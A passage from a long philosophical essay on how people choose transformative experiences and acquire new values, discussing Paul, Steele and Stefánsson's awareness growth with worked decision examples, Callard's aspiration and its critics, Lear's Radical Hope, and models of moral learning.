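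Elizabeth Harman made a similar case in 2015, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She argued that a woman who has cared for a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has some evidence about what parenthood is like. Paul replied that if the earlier experience was similar enough, the woman had already undergone the transformation, so parenthood would not be transformative for her. This reply preserves Paul's definition of a transformative experience, but it also means that fewer people face her problem than her argument first suggested. Sharadin (2015) argues that people can form reasonable expectations about parenthood, and that these are enough to make the ordinary way of choosing rational. For instance, many graduate students already know how it feels to be short of money and sleep, as new parents usually are.

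Paul also objects that a choice based on other people's ratings is not authentic, because the chooser has not assigned the values herself. Dougherty and colleagues answer that a person can aim to satisfy her own preferences while learning from others what would satisfy them. In another of Paul's examples, Anne, who has always expected motherhood to make her miserable, has a child because the evidence shows she would be better off. Paul finds this decision bizarre too, but Dougherty and colleagues think Anne has only revised a belief about her own happiness.

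This seems right as long as Anne's evidence is about people like her, which can be hard to establish. Drawing on Sarah Moss, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with childbirth. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided whether to have an epidural can't assume that her own chance of finding birth miraculous is 50 per cent. Dougherty and colleagues accept that evidence about large choices is often limited or confusing, but they point out that this is a familiar problem and isn't specific to new experiences.

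People's own forecasts may also be better than Paul assumes. Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. But a person could predict her feelings fairly well and still not know what she will come to care about for its own sake.

Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, deny that epistemically transformative experiences pose a general problem for rational choice. They hold that people can choose rationally under ordinary uncertainty about how good an outcome will be. They think Paul's problem does arise for someone who cares above all about what experiences are like, but they argue that revelation does not solve it for that person.

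### Outcomes missing from the list

Someone trying durian for the first time can list the possible results, which are liking it and not liking it. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, argue that a prospective parent's list of possible experiences, by contrast, is incomplete.

Awareness growth occurs when a person realises that the world might differ in a way she had not considered and that matters to her choice. In growth by refinement, she recognises a new feature of the situation. A father might discover that his enjoyment of other people's company depends greatly on how sociable his child is. In growth by expansion, she recognises a new possibility for a feature she already had in mind. A mother who expected to be either rested or exhausted might discover a kind of tiredness in which she can still function fairly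 well.

Steele and Stefánsson reach this view mainly by ruling out the alternatives. If the parent could list every possible experience and just didn't know which she would have, she would face an ordinary problem in decision theory. A lack of precise probabilities would make the problem harder, but they do not think it would explain why parenthood seems so unlike other choices. Their reasoning works better for parenthood than for the scientist in the black-and-white room, who can name the outcome "I see something red" and still not know what it is like. They accept that it also applies well beyond new feelings, because anyone who tries something new may meet possibilities she has never thought of.

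Sometimes a possibility is missing from a list only because nobody thought of it. Nomy Arpaly, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, points out that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. Most people have never considered this, but they see it at once when someone mentions it. A prospective parent can fill some gaps in her list by asking parents what surprised them. She may still suspect that other possibilities are missing, without knowing what they are.

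Steele and Stefánsson use a single entry, a catch-all, to stand for every possibility a person has not thought of. For example, a woman deciding whether to leave her city job and take over a hill farm might list two possibilities, that the farm prospers and that it fails, and add a catch-all for anything else.

| | Farm prospers | Farm fails | Something she has not thought of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
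| Value of the new life | 10 | −5 | ? |
| Value of staying | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For simplicity, staying is worth 4 throughout, though life in the city could hold surprises too. The named entries may also be incomplete: "Farm prospers" covers many different lives, and she may later learn to distinguish some of them in ways that matter to her. Steele and Stefánsson model this in the same way as discovering what the catch-all contained, since the catch-all is the least specific description on the list and discovering its contents means learning to describe it more finely.

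### Giving the catch-all a value

The woman can't picture what the catch-all contains, but she may be able to estimate how she would rate it once she knew. Steele and Stefánsson propose a version of the reflection principle for this purpose, which they call Awareness Reflection:

v(f(E) | v⁺) = v⁺(f(E))

Here f is an option, E is an event (possibly the catch-all), and f(E) is the outcome if she takes the option and the event occurs. Her present scale of values is v, and v⁺ is a scale she might have after her awareness has grown. Supposing she will come to have v⁺, she should now give the outcome the value it has on v⁺. If she knew that she would rate the farm's surprises at 20 once she was more aware, she should rate them at 20 today, even without knowing what they are.

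The principle applies only if her awareness grows and no other change makes her less enlightened. She must have thought of v⁺ as a possibility. The two scales must also be comparable, which was the difficulty with the later mother's 9.

Usually she won't know which scale she will have. She can then take the average of the ratings she might give, weighted by their probabilities:

v(f(E)) = Σᵢ P(vᵢ⁺) vᵢ⁺(f(E))

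This also requires her to be sure that her awareness will grow and that she will not change in any other way. She must expect to keep the same probabilities for the events on her list, including the catch-all, and she must not mind which of the scales she ends up with. A woman who dreads becoming someone who loves farming does mind, so she can't use the formula as it stands.

It also matters whether her choice affects what she learns. Steele and Stefánsson's derivation starts with the probability of each later scale supposing the outcome occurs, but their final formula omits this supposition. The woman may not learn what farming would bring unless she farms. If so, she should use the probabilities supposing she takes the farm, as with Mary's lottery ticket.

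Suppose a more aware self would be equally likely to rate the catch-all at 20 or at −10. Its value now is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−10) = 5, and the new life is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = 4.5

This is more than the 4 she would get by staying. If the bad rating has a probability of 0.75, the catch-all is worth 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × (−10) = −2.5. The new life is then worth 3.0, and she should stay. The two options tie when that probability is about 0.58.

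If she ignored the catch-all and divided its probability proportionally between the two named events, the farm would be worth 3.5/0.8, or about 4.4, and she would move. So in the pessimistic case she prefers the farm supposing one of the named events happens, but prefers staying overall. These preferences are consistent, and an observer who knew them and her probabilities could infer that she rates the catch-all below 2.5. Steele and Stefánsson say that researchers on awareness growth generally accept such inferences. But the observer only learns the rating she already has, while Awareness Reflection gives her a way to arrive at one.

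Her probabilities may change along with her ratings. Suppose the self who would rate the surprises at 20 would give them a probability of 0.1, while the self who would rate them at −10 would give them 0.3. Each divides the remaining probability between prosperity and failure in the original proportions. If she is equally likely to become either self, the average probability is still 0.2 and the average rating is still 5. But the catch-all now contributes 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.3 × (−10) = −0.5 to the total, instead of 1. The farm is worth 3.0, and she should stay. Steele and Stefánsson's more general principle handles cases like this by averaging the products of probability and value. They defend it by arguing that someone who violates it could make a series of choices that is sure to leave her worse off.

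### Where the numbers come from

Steele and Stefánsson suggest that the woman estimate these figures by looking at people like herself who have already made the change, and at her own past. They take the appeal to past experience from Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who wrote about environmental interventions and used something like the rule that surprises sometimes happen and are always bad. Steele and Stefánsson think people can be more discriminating. Someone who has changed careers before may have found the surprises sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad, and can expect much the same again.

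Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø come closer to letting the catch-all's value express a person's general attitude to the unknown. An adventurous woman would rate it high and a cautious one low. This resembles Paul's revelation. Steele and Stefánsson regard it as a last resort because it reduces everything the catch-all might contain to something like surprise at one's own attitudes. It also seems to commit the adventurous woman to rating the surprises of heroin as highly as those of farming.

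Past experience is a better guide, but a limited one. Most people make few choices as large as this one, so they have little experience of their own to draw on. They can ask others, but those who gave up farming may have moved away and be harder to find. The woman also judges her past surprises by values that those surprises helped to give her. If she once worked in a hospice and came to care about the dying, she will now count that as a good surprise, but people easily give this kind of retrospective endorsement.

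The record helps least when the surprises could be extreme. Villiger defends Paul's claim that the unknown value of an experience can always outweigh what a person knows about an outcome. If that is right, a tiny change in probability could reverse the woman's decision. If a more aware self is equally likely to rate the catch-all at 200 or −200, the catch-all is worth 0 now, the farm is worth 3.5, and she should stay. If the good rating has a 51 per cent chance instead, the catch-all is worth 4, the farm is worth 4.3, and she should go. Nobody can distinguish 50 per cent from 51 using their experience of past surprises, so she would have little reason to trust the answer.

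She may be able to avoid the problem by moving in smaller steps. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her view, thought that people can make very large decisions reasonably even if they can't make them rationally in the usual sense. They can soften the break with their old lives and keep a way back, as a couple do when they live together before marrying. Suppose the woman can rent the farm for a year and will know by the end how it has turned out, and that going back to the city would then be worth 3 instead of 4. On the pessimistic forecast, where the bad rating has a probability of 0.75, she would stay on the farm if it prospered or if the surprise was good, and otherwise go home. The trial is worth

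0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × (0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 3) = 7.35

On the same forecast, moving for good is worth 3.0. Being able to go home also limits how much a terrible surprise could harm her. But a couple can't have a child for a trial year. The calculation also assumes that after a year on the farm the woman will still be a good judge of whether to go home.

### Deciding which later selves to trust

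A year on the farm may change her values as well as inform her. Steele and Stefánsson consider growth in awareness that comes with a change in fundamental values. A person may expect it to make her wiser, or to turn her into someone else, to whom she has no reason to defer. They answer that in either case she can defer only to those possible future selves who are more enlightened, and that she surely has at least a little confidence that she might become one of them.

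To follow this advice, she has to decide which selves to trust. Suppose she expects half of the selves who would rate the surprises at 20 to have found something worth caring about, such as an old breed of sheep that only a few farms still keep. The other half would give the same rating because months of isolation had dulled their interest in anything else. If she first thought 20 and −10 equally likely and now leaves out the isolated selves, the chances become one third for 20 and two thirds for −10. The value of the catch-all falls from 5 to 0 and the value of the farm from 4.5 to 3.5, so she should stay. She has changed only her opinion of which selves to trust, and her forecast of how each self would rate the farm is the same as before.

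Even if she leaves out the isolated selves, she could still become one, so she should list isolation as a separate outcome and rate it by standards she trusts. That would probably make the farm look even worse. Testimony calls for the same caution. Everyone who visited the Mystery Closet praised it, but if the experience worked by making people crave more of it, their praise would be poor evidence that it was worth having.

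Steele and Stefánsson advise the chooser to ask how someone exactly like herself, but more aware, would judge the outcome. This advice is clear enough when the discovery concerns something she already cares about. The mother who discovers a new kind of tiredness can judge it by her old wish for rest. The advice is less clear when the chooser acquires a new ultimate value. If the woman on the farm comes to care about the sheep for their own sake, she is no longer exactly like her earlier self. She may say that she has become aware of what the breed is worth, while her friends in the city think she values the sheep because she has been alone too long.

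She can settle part of this beforehand by considering the process that would change her values. She can say today that isolation and exhaustion would make her a poor judge of what matters, without knowing what she would come to value in better conditions. But she needs a standard for judging such processes before she chooses, and that standard may also be incomplete.

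## Aspiration: working towards a value only partly grasped

The woman choosing between the farm and the city had to decide beforehand which of her possible later selves to trust. Callard thinks posing the problem this way puts too much weight on a single choice. On her view, people usually acquire a value by working towards it, often for years, and learning more about what they are working towards as they go. She calls this process aspiration, and thinks people seldom acquire a value by deciding to and waiting for the decision to change them.

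Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, applies this view to a couple thinking about having a child. They already have some idea of what being a parent would be like, because they have probably watched other people's children with that question in mind and imagined it many times. There may be a moment when they say "let's go for it", but it comes partway through a longer change. Sometimes there is no such moment, and a person may just notice that she has been trying for some time to be less spiteful to someone close to her. When Callard began her doctorate in classics, she would have thought it presumptuous to say that she had decided to become a classicist, because she understood so little of what was good about it.

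Callard compares a person's character to a boat that its crew must rebuild at sea, an image that comes from the philosopher Otto Neurath. She points out that the crew could go on replacing parts until a rowing boat had become a warship, without ever leaving the boat. On her reading, people can likewise come to have very different values, although the image is often taken to mean that they can only repair the values they already have.

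### The music student

Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class. Her interest begins with something her existing values did not lead her to expect, such as a performance that moves her. This gives her only a glimpse of music's value, and years later she will say that she had no idea at the time what was really valuable about it.

She then becomes dissatisfied with her response. If someone asks why she is taking the class, she can mention the value of music, but the answer sounds hollow to her because she doesn't yet appreciate that value. When a symphony bores her, she suspects that she is missing something. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls her Jane and compares her with a classmate, Brad. Both want good grades. Brad would be happy to get them without understanding music, but Jane would reject any way of getting them that didn't also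 help her appreciate music.

Jane's interest in music is still too weak to keep her going, so she relies on other motives as well. She works for the grade and for her teacher's approval. She promises herself chocolate if she listens a little longer, and imagines making a dramatic entrance at a concert hall. She arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she can't back out and see a film instead, and once there she pinches herself to stay awake. A music lover would need none of this. Callard says that the pinching is a sign of not appreciating music. It counts as a response to music's value only because Jane does it to become someone who can listen without it.

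Jane also relies on her teacher differently from the way a patient relies on a doctor. The patient knows that she wants to be cured, and she doesn't need to learn medicine herself. Jane can't leave the understanding of music to her teacher, because that understanding is what she came for. She can't yet tell whether she is listening well, so she has to accept other people's judgement of her progress. She needs this help less and less as she learns.

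Eventually she buys season tickets, notices how performances of the same piece differ, and minds when she has to miss a concert. She can now say why she listens. She may add that she was after this all along, although she couldn't have described it when she began.

Jane trusts the class and expects to care more about music by the end of it. This is consistent with the earlier result that a change a person fully trusts cannot have a known direction, because that result concerned her estimate of how much music is worth, which may already be high. She expects the other parts of valuing music to grow, such as her pleasure in listening and her readiness to give up an evening for it. Her estimate could still move either way, since she may find more in music than people had told her, or less.

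It can be hard for an aspirant to know how well she is doing. Callard distinguishes trying to like something from pretending to like it, and Thomason agrees that they differ but doubts that people can easily tell them apart. Someone who takes up yoga may not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so, and her friends may not know either, especially if she thinks she ought to enjoy yoga. In *Aspiration*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with the economist Robin Hanson, Callard accepts that people sometimes put great effort into loving a person or a subject and fail.

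### Aspiration and ambition

Some long efforts at self-improvement are ambition rather than aspiration. An ambitious person pursues something large and difficult whose value she already understands, such as wealth or a secure career. If she goes to medical school for a stable income, she knows why she wants to pass anatomy, even if she has no idea how. An aspiring doctor is also trying to find out what is good about practising medicine. The ambitious student may come to care about her patients too, without having set out to do so.

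Other people change themselves to serve a value they already have. Callard discusses a newspaper story about a Wall Street banker who had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager. His parents discouraged him, and he worked in computing and then finance before leaving for clown school. He needed courage to leave, but he had little to learn about what he wanted. Callard contrasts him with the aspirant, who can't return to her true desires because she is still forming them.

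Callard also says that aspirants depend on other people in a way that the ambitious don't. Wolfson, in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, disputes this. A social climber who studies wine to impress people has to let experts correct him, or he will embarrass himself. But the blues musician Paul Pena, who fell in love with the throat singing of Tuva, in southern Siberia, taught himself to do it. These cases suggest that how much help a person needs depends mostly on the activity. Aspirants differ from the ambitious in that they are still learning what makes the activity worthwhile.

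### A reason with two faces

Jane's reason for listening to the symphony is hard to state. If she says she listens because music is valuable in itself, she claims a greater love of it than she has. If she says she wants a good grade, she sounds like Brad. Giving both reasons doesn't help, according to Callard, because then she would sound like a music lover who has oddly signed up for a beginners' class.

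Callard concludes that Jane acts on a single reason with two faces. The proximate face is whatever appeals to her now, such as the grade. The distal face is the value of music as the person she hopes to become would understand it. Callard calls such a reason proleptic, meaning anticipatory. Jane knows that she doesn't fully grasp this reason, and she acts partly in order to do so.

This is also how Callard answers the dilemma about acquiring new values. The dilemma rests on the assumption that a new value rationally connected to a person's old values must follow from them, and so can't really be new. Callard keeps the connection but reverses its direction. Jane's early efforts get their point from the values of her later self, which also set the standard for judging whether the efforts succeed. In the same way, a child's wobbly R is a poor attempt at a letter she can't yet form. Jane's present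 hopes and half-formed ideas, not anything in the future, cause her efforts, but she can't yet fully apply the standard they have to meet.

Callard rejects the objection that Jane is simply following the value of music and that her later self has nothing to do with it. She replies that music's value doesn't guide Jane as it guides a music lover. To explain how pinching herself could be a response to music at all, we have to mention the listener she is trying to become. Callard accepts that this makes aspirants rather self-absorbed. Someone trying to become kind may hurt a friend and then worry about her own lack of progress when she should be thinking about the friend.

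But the later self can't have authority just because she comes later. Wolfson describes a medical student who wants to help people but whose training exposes her to wealth, and as a result she becomes a specialist who cares more about her income. This doctor is the student's later self, but she isn't the one the student looked up to. Callard can say that the standard is the self the student hoped to become. We then need to know why that self deserves the student's respect, and the natural answer is that such a doctor would see what is good about medicine.

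### Whether Jane's present motives are enough

Callard also uses Jane's case to argue against internalism about reasons, which Bernard Williams defended in 1979. On this view, a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach that reason by sound deliberation from his present motives. A man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink from a bottle that he thinks contains gin but really contains petrol, because nothing he wants would lead him to drink it if he knew the truth. Williams understood deliberation broadly, so it could include imagining how things might turn out or working out what would make for an entertaining evening.

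Callard thinks that Jane could not reach the distal face of her reason even through this kind of deliberation. A man who wants an entertaining evening already knows why he should finish his work first, even if he hasn't chosen between a party and a film. Jane has to act before she fully knows what she is acting for, because she finds out by listening. She needs the class because she can't imagine her way to a full appreciation of music.

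Callard supports this with the example of two women who enjoy music to the same small degree. Sue is satisfied with that, while Anne aspires to appreciate music more. Callard says that only Anne has a reason to take the class, so her reason can't come from the desire they share. A weak desire for music explains why someone would listen to a little music, but not why she would try to strengthen that desire.

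Wolfson, defending Williams's side, replies that the two women already have different motives. Anne is dissatisfied with how little she gets from music, or curious about what she is missing, and Sue is neither. These are ordinary present motives, and Anne needs very little deliberation to get from either of them to enrolling in a class. Wolfson's position seems to me the stronger one.

Anne's present motives can give her the reason she needs to take the class, even if they can't give her the reason she will one day have for listening.

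An internalist might also appeal to a standing desire for whatever is good, which would give Anne a reason to enrol if she believes that music is worth appreciating. But this desire, like Paul's wish for revelation, is too general to explain why she chose music. The internalist therefore has to appeal to Anne's curiosity about music in particular, which her first glimpse of it can explain.

In the Minds Almost Meeting conversation, Hanson leans towards the sceptic's view that people like Anne only learn facts about values they had all along, like someone who tries a mushroom sauce and finds that she likes mushrooms. Callard replies that one could also say a geometry pupil discovers she was always the sort of person who would accept the theorem, but the pupil still had to learn it. Callard's reply shows that having the potential to value something is different from valuing it, though Hanson's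 description may be enough for the mushroom example.

### Doing without a new kind of reason

Wolfson's main complaint is that Callard's student doesn't seem to like music. She feels guilty about not appreciating it and bribes herself to sit through it, so her real concern seems to be her own shortcomings. New lovers, he says, don't have to force themselves to pay attention to each other. He describes a different student, who has heard something that absorbed or puzzled her and wants to hear more. She can explain herself perfectly well by saying that music interests her, or that other people seem to get more out of it than she does. When her enthusiasm fades, she tries to remember what drew her in. If she can't, she may reasonably decide that music isn't for her.

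Katsafanas reaches a similar conclusion from his own experience of running. He once hated it, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and meeting a challenge. He kept at it for those reasons and tried to enjoy the running itself. It became easier, and he began to notice things he hadn't expected to enjoy, such as his control over his fatigue. Eventually he loved running for its own sake. He had good enough reasons at every stage, and they changed and multiplied.

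He also doubts that reasons must be of a special kind if they can't simply be added together. A good tennis player wants to win, but not by playing against children, and she wants a challenge, but not one that comes from putting stones in her shoes. She wants a difficult opponent whom she can beat, and we can understand that without a theory of two-faced reasons. It is also not unusual to act with a poor understanding of one's goal. A man arguing with a friend knows that he is arguing about who was at fault, but he may not see the old resentment that keeps him arguing.

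Callard anticipated part of this criticism. She accepts that her own weak appreciation of classics helped her start, but compares standing on it to standing in the mud of a swamp. She thinks college students show the difference best. They aren't small children, whose teachers can decide what is good for them, and they aren't informed customers either, because an education is partly meant to teach them what to want. This describes many students well, but Wolfson and Katsafanas can accept it, because a student can have ordinary reasons for wanting to learn what is worth wanting.

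The critics therefore seem right that Jane's behaviour doesn't require a new kind of reason. Callard's account is more useful for explaining what would count as success. Jane would have failed if she left the class with a good grade and her taste unchanged, because she isn't trying to satisfy her present taste more efficiently. This also limits what she can endorse beforehand. Her present reasons support taking the next step, and continuing for as long as she keeps finding something in the music, but they don't commit her to whatever she ends up valuing.

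### Aspiring to something bad

The same steps could lead a person to terrible values. Suppose a lonely man visits a religious community and is struck by how calm and purposeful its members are. He doesn't share their devotion to the leader, and he blames himself for not feeling it. He keeps attending, at first mainly for the company and approval, and lets older members judge his progress. After three years he can explain at length why obedience to the leader matters more than anything else, and he pities the man he used to be. A torturer's apprentice might come to value cruelty in much the same way.

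In *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, Callard argues that no one can aspire to be a gangster, because aspiration is a form of learning and people can't learn what isn't there. The would-be gangster may want money and power, but then he is only ambitious. If being a gangster has no further value, he has nothing to discover. She could say the same of the recruit, who thinks he is coming to see the worth of obedience. He would be like someone who spends years studying a perpetual-motion machine and believes he is beginning to understand how it works.

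Thomason worries that this makes the theory too moralistic. Motörhead's singer said in 1975 that the band would be the dirtiest rock and roll band in the world, and they could clearly work towards that by playing louder and faster. Many people would struggle to say what is good about that goal, but it would be odd to conclude that the band couldn't aspire to it. Wolfson asks why Callard needs the restriction, since gangsters plainly value things, such as their code of silence. If the aim is to explain how people come to value things, it should be enough that the gangsters value them.

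Callard needs this condition because she wants aspiration to be learning, and a person who comes to value something worthless has learned nothing about its worth. But the recruit can't use her theory to find out whether he is aspiring. To think that he is, he must already believe there is something good to learn. He does believe this, and his later self will agree. On Callard's view, Jane has a proleptic reason and the recruit doesn't, but they may be unable to tell the difference from their own experience. On the critics' view, both have ordinary reasons to find out more, and the recruit loses his if he learns that the community punishes doubt or cuts people off from their friends.

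### Hoping for a good that nobody can describe

Jane knows which value she is after, even if she understands it poorly. She also has a teacher, and a concert hall full of people who already love music. Katsafanas points out that all of Callard's aspirants have models like these, and that she doesn't seem to consider anyone who aspires to value something nobody else values. Aspiration can still lead to surprises. Callard set out to appreciate classics and came to feel grateful to the scribes. Her reasons for studying Greek supported the search, but they gave her no reason beforehand to feel grateful to the scribes.

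The philosopher Jonathan Lear discusses a harder case in his 2006 book *Radical Hope*. Plenty Coups was a chief of the Crow, a people of the northern Great Plains whose life had centred on hunting buffalo and fighting rival tribes. A warrior won honour by counting coups, for example by striking an armed enemy with a coup-stick. He might also plant the stick in the ground during a battle to show that he would not retreat past it. By the late 1880s the buffalo had gone, the Crow were living on a reservation, and the United States government no longer allowed them to go to war. When Plenty Coups told his life story in old age, he stopped at the disappearance of the buffalo and said that after this "nothing happened".

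A great deal did happen to him afterwards. He farmed, and he travelled to Washington to defend his people's land. Lear suggests he may have meant that the Crow had lost the terms in which an act could count as brave or a life as good. A man could still push a stick into the ground, but without a battle this no longer counted as planting a coup-stick. Even cooking a meal had once helped people prepare to hunt or fight, but now it only kept them alive.

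As a boy, Plenty Coups had a dream in which the buffalo vanished and strange spotted animals took their place. A storm then flattened a forest and left only one tree, the home of the chickadee, a small bird that listens to others and learns from their successes and failures. The Crow elders took the dream to mean that white people would take over the country, and that the tribe might keep its land if it learned to listen as the chickadee does. The dream didn't show them what a good life without the buffalo would be like. On Lear's reading, Plenty Coups hoped that there would still be one, and that his people would come to understand it. Lear calls this hope radical because the person hoping doesn't yet have the concepts to grasp the good they hope for.

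Plenty Coups could not endorse the values later generations of Crow would hold, because he didn't know what they would be. But he could endorse a way of responding to the changes the Crow faced, which was to learn from other peoples, including the whites, while remaining Crow. In practice this meant siding with the United States against the Sioux, keeping as much land as possible and encouraging the young to go to school. He could approve of this response without approving of the changes themselves, which the Crow had not chosen.

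His reasons for hope were largely religious. He trusted the dream and believed that God was good. Lear also offers a reason that doesn't depend on religion, which is that human beings are limited, and it would be surprising if they could already understand everything good. That is plausible, but it only supports the belief that such goods exist, and the Crow also needed a reason to think they could reach one. Lear's defence here is partly practical, since despair would have ended the search, while hope helped people to keep looking. But hope can also keep people looking in the wrong place, as the recruit's does.

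Prudence explains some of what Plenty Coups did, since the Sioux were old enemies and he could see that the United States was likely to win. But it doesn't explain why he expected anything better than survival. The outcome can't show that he was right to expect it, because he had to choose before he knew the outcome, and the Crow kept only part of their land. Unlike Jane, he had no later self to look up to, because nobody could yet say how to live well as a Crow without the buffalo. He did have the chickadee's habit of listening, which his people already admired and could still practise after almost everything else they admired had become impossible.

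## How people come to see new things as mattering

The Crow hoped to find a new way to live by listening to other peoples. A person can also learn what matters from how her own life goes, from looking more closely at someone she thought she knew, or from noticing that she judges two similar cases differently. These processes fail in different ways, so good reasons for trusting one may not apply to another.

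### Feedback from experience

Trial and error is the simplest way people come to see new things as mattering. In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. If he happens to drink something clear and feels better, he may start to want that instead, without finding out why it helped.

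Lonnie changes what he wants to drink but keeps his ultimate values. Railton made a larger claim in 2014, in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale*. He argued that emotions belong to a learning system, which forms expectations about how good or bad things will be and revises them when experience turns out differently. Psychologists often model this kind of learning as

V′ = V + α(R − V)

where V is the value a person expects, R is the value she experiences, V′ is her new expectation, and α, between 0 and 1, is how fast she learns. Suppose a woman starts visiting patients in a hospice. She expects a visit to be worth 2 to her, but each one turns out to be worth 7. If α is 0.2, her expectation rises to 3 after the first visit, 3.8 after the second and about 6.5 after the tenth. Nobody has argued with her, and she may notice only that she has begun to look forward to Thursdays.

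If R measures only the woman's own comfort, she can learn only which things comfort her, and she will value the visits as a means to that comfort. Railton answers that people also respond to how things go for others, by imagining themselves in other people's situations, so R can include a patient's relief at having company. If she still wanted the patients to have company when someone else took over the visits, that would be one sign that she had acquired a new ultimate value.

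In *Practical Induction* (1997), Elijah Millgram argues that people learn what to pursue from experience much as they learn facts. Someone who has found several things good infers that things of that kind are worth having. Millgram thinks people need this ability because they keep meeting situations for which their existing aims did not prepare them. But what they infer depends on how they classify the things they found good. Someone who has spent three good afternoons at a hospice might come to care about the dying, the old or the lonely, since the experience could support any of these conclusions.

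Feelings can also mislead, as they do with an addictive drug. Bad luck can also end the learning early, so mistaken dislikes tend to last longer than mistaken enthusiasms. Suppose half the visits are worth 10 and half −4, for an average of 3, and α is 0.5. If her first visit is bad, her expectation falls from 2 to −1, and she stops going and never finds out that she was wrong. If her first visit is good, her expectation rises to 6, which is too high, but she keeps going and later visits can correct it.

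Meaning Labs, drawing on Ruth Chang, Charles Taylor and David Velleman, gives emotion a different role. In a difficult situation, a person finds that the values she lives by are inadequate. Her emotions help her learn what was missing, and she arrives at new values that she recognises as upgrades. This describes many people's experience well. But this recognition is retrospective endorsement, and the recruit to the religious community would report the same thing.

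Someone who starts visiting patients at a hospice can foresee that the visits may change how she feels, and even that she may come to care about the patients. She has much less idea who else she will come to care about as a result.

### Looking again

People can also change their view of someone without any new experience of them. Iris Murdoch's example, in *The Idea of Perfection* (1964), is a mother-in-law, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, brusque and tiresomely childish. M is always polite to D and never shows her opinion. To rule out any change in outward behaviour, Murdoch lets the reader suppose that D has emigrated or died. M then admits to herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple and delightfully youthful.

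M has only her memories to work from. She notices different things in them and describes them in different words. In doing so, she may come to care about D for D's own sake. She may also come to value spontaneity, which she used to regard as bad manners.

Murdoch accepts that M might be deceiving herself. Affection can distort a person's view as much as jealousy can, and a mother-in-law who has resolved to think well of D probably will. If M is looking honestly, she must be able to reach a lower opinion as well as a higher one. Her jealousy gives her a reason to think somewhat better of D before she looks again, just as the woman studying wild rivers had a reason to raise her valuation before the study began. Although M can name the bias she is correcting, she can't yet say what she will see without it, so she should be prepared to discover that D is spontaneous and also rather unkind.

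Some people have a motive not to see that something matters. In 2012 the psychologist Brock Bastian and his colleagues argued that many people care about animals but also eat them, and ease the conflict by denying that those animals have much of a mind. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered replication, *Revisiting The Motivated Denial Of Mind To Animals Used For Food*, which supported the idea, though the effect was weaker than in the original study. Someone who denies for this reason that pigs have much of a mind may sincerely believe that she has considered the question.

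### From one case to another

A friend can sometimes get past that kind of resistance by starting from something the person already believes. Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this consistency reasoning in *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012). Suppose a woman would be horrified if her neighbour kept a dog in a cage too small to turn round in, but she buys bacon from pigs that live in such cages. When her friend points this out, the woman looks for a difference between the animals that would justify treating them differently. If she can't find one, she feels uneasy, and this pushes her to change her mind about one of the cases.

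She holds three views that cannot all be true: that caging the dog is wrong, that caging the pigs is acceptable, and that no difference between them matters. Since at most two can be true, her degrees of confidence in the three should add up to no more than 2. If they are 0.95, 0.8 and 0.7, they add up to 2.45, so she has to lower them by at least 0.45 in total.

The arithmetic doesn't determine which of them to lower. She could give up bacon, stop worrying about the dog, or decide that dogs and pigs differ morally. People usually keep the judgement they hold most firmly, so consistency reasoning works well only when their firmest judgements are sound. Someone who is more certain that eating pigs is acceptable than that he must be kind to dogs could reason his way into treating dogs worse.

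Heng (2024), in *Moral change*, argues that most explanations of how people change their moral views leave out a step. Besides reasoning about the new information, people recall their central values and concerns and decide whether they can endorse the new view given these. This could explain why the friend's argument persuades one person to give up bacon but leads another, who grew up on a pig farm, to look for a difference. It also suggests that people may reject a good argument because accepting it would mean giving up something they care about more.

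Consistency reasoning should be the easiest kind of moral learning to foresee, because it starts from judgements a person already holds. The woman could in principle have compared the dog and the pigs years earlier. She and Anna, who became a vegetarian, are both good examples for the sceptic about value change.

### Working out a rule from a few examples

Most people first learn what is wrong from other people, often through examples. A child who sees her brother get into trouble for dropping litter might conclude that people must not drop litter, or that they must not leave litter on the ground, whoever dropped it. People tend to understand rules as forbidding what someone does, not what they allow. Some researchers explain such distinctions by emotion and others by an inborn moral grammar. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, propose that people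 arrive at them by ordinary statistical reasoning.

They rely on the size principle, which also helps to explain how children learn words. Suppose someone rolls a hidden die three times and calls out 3, 1 and 4. The die has either four sides or ten. The probability of these rolls is (1/4)³ with the four-sided die and (1/10)³ with the ten-sided one, so the four-sided die is about 16 times as likely to produce them. If both dice were equally likely to begin with, there is a 94 per cent chance that the die has four sides. In the same way, if the child only sees people get into trouble for dropping litter, the narrower rule explains this better, because under the wider rule she would also expect to see people get into trouble for walking past it.

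After a single example of someone breaking a rule by intentionally causing an outcome, participants in the experiments inferred that the rule did not prohibit allowing that outcome. The size principle alone justifies only a weaker inference. If people break a wider rule, which prohibits both, by allowing the outcome as often as by causing it, that rule covers twice as many offences as the narrower one, and one example makes the narrower rule only 67 per cent likely.

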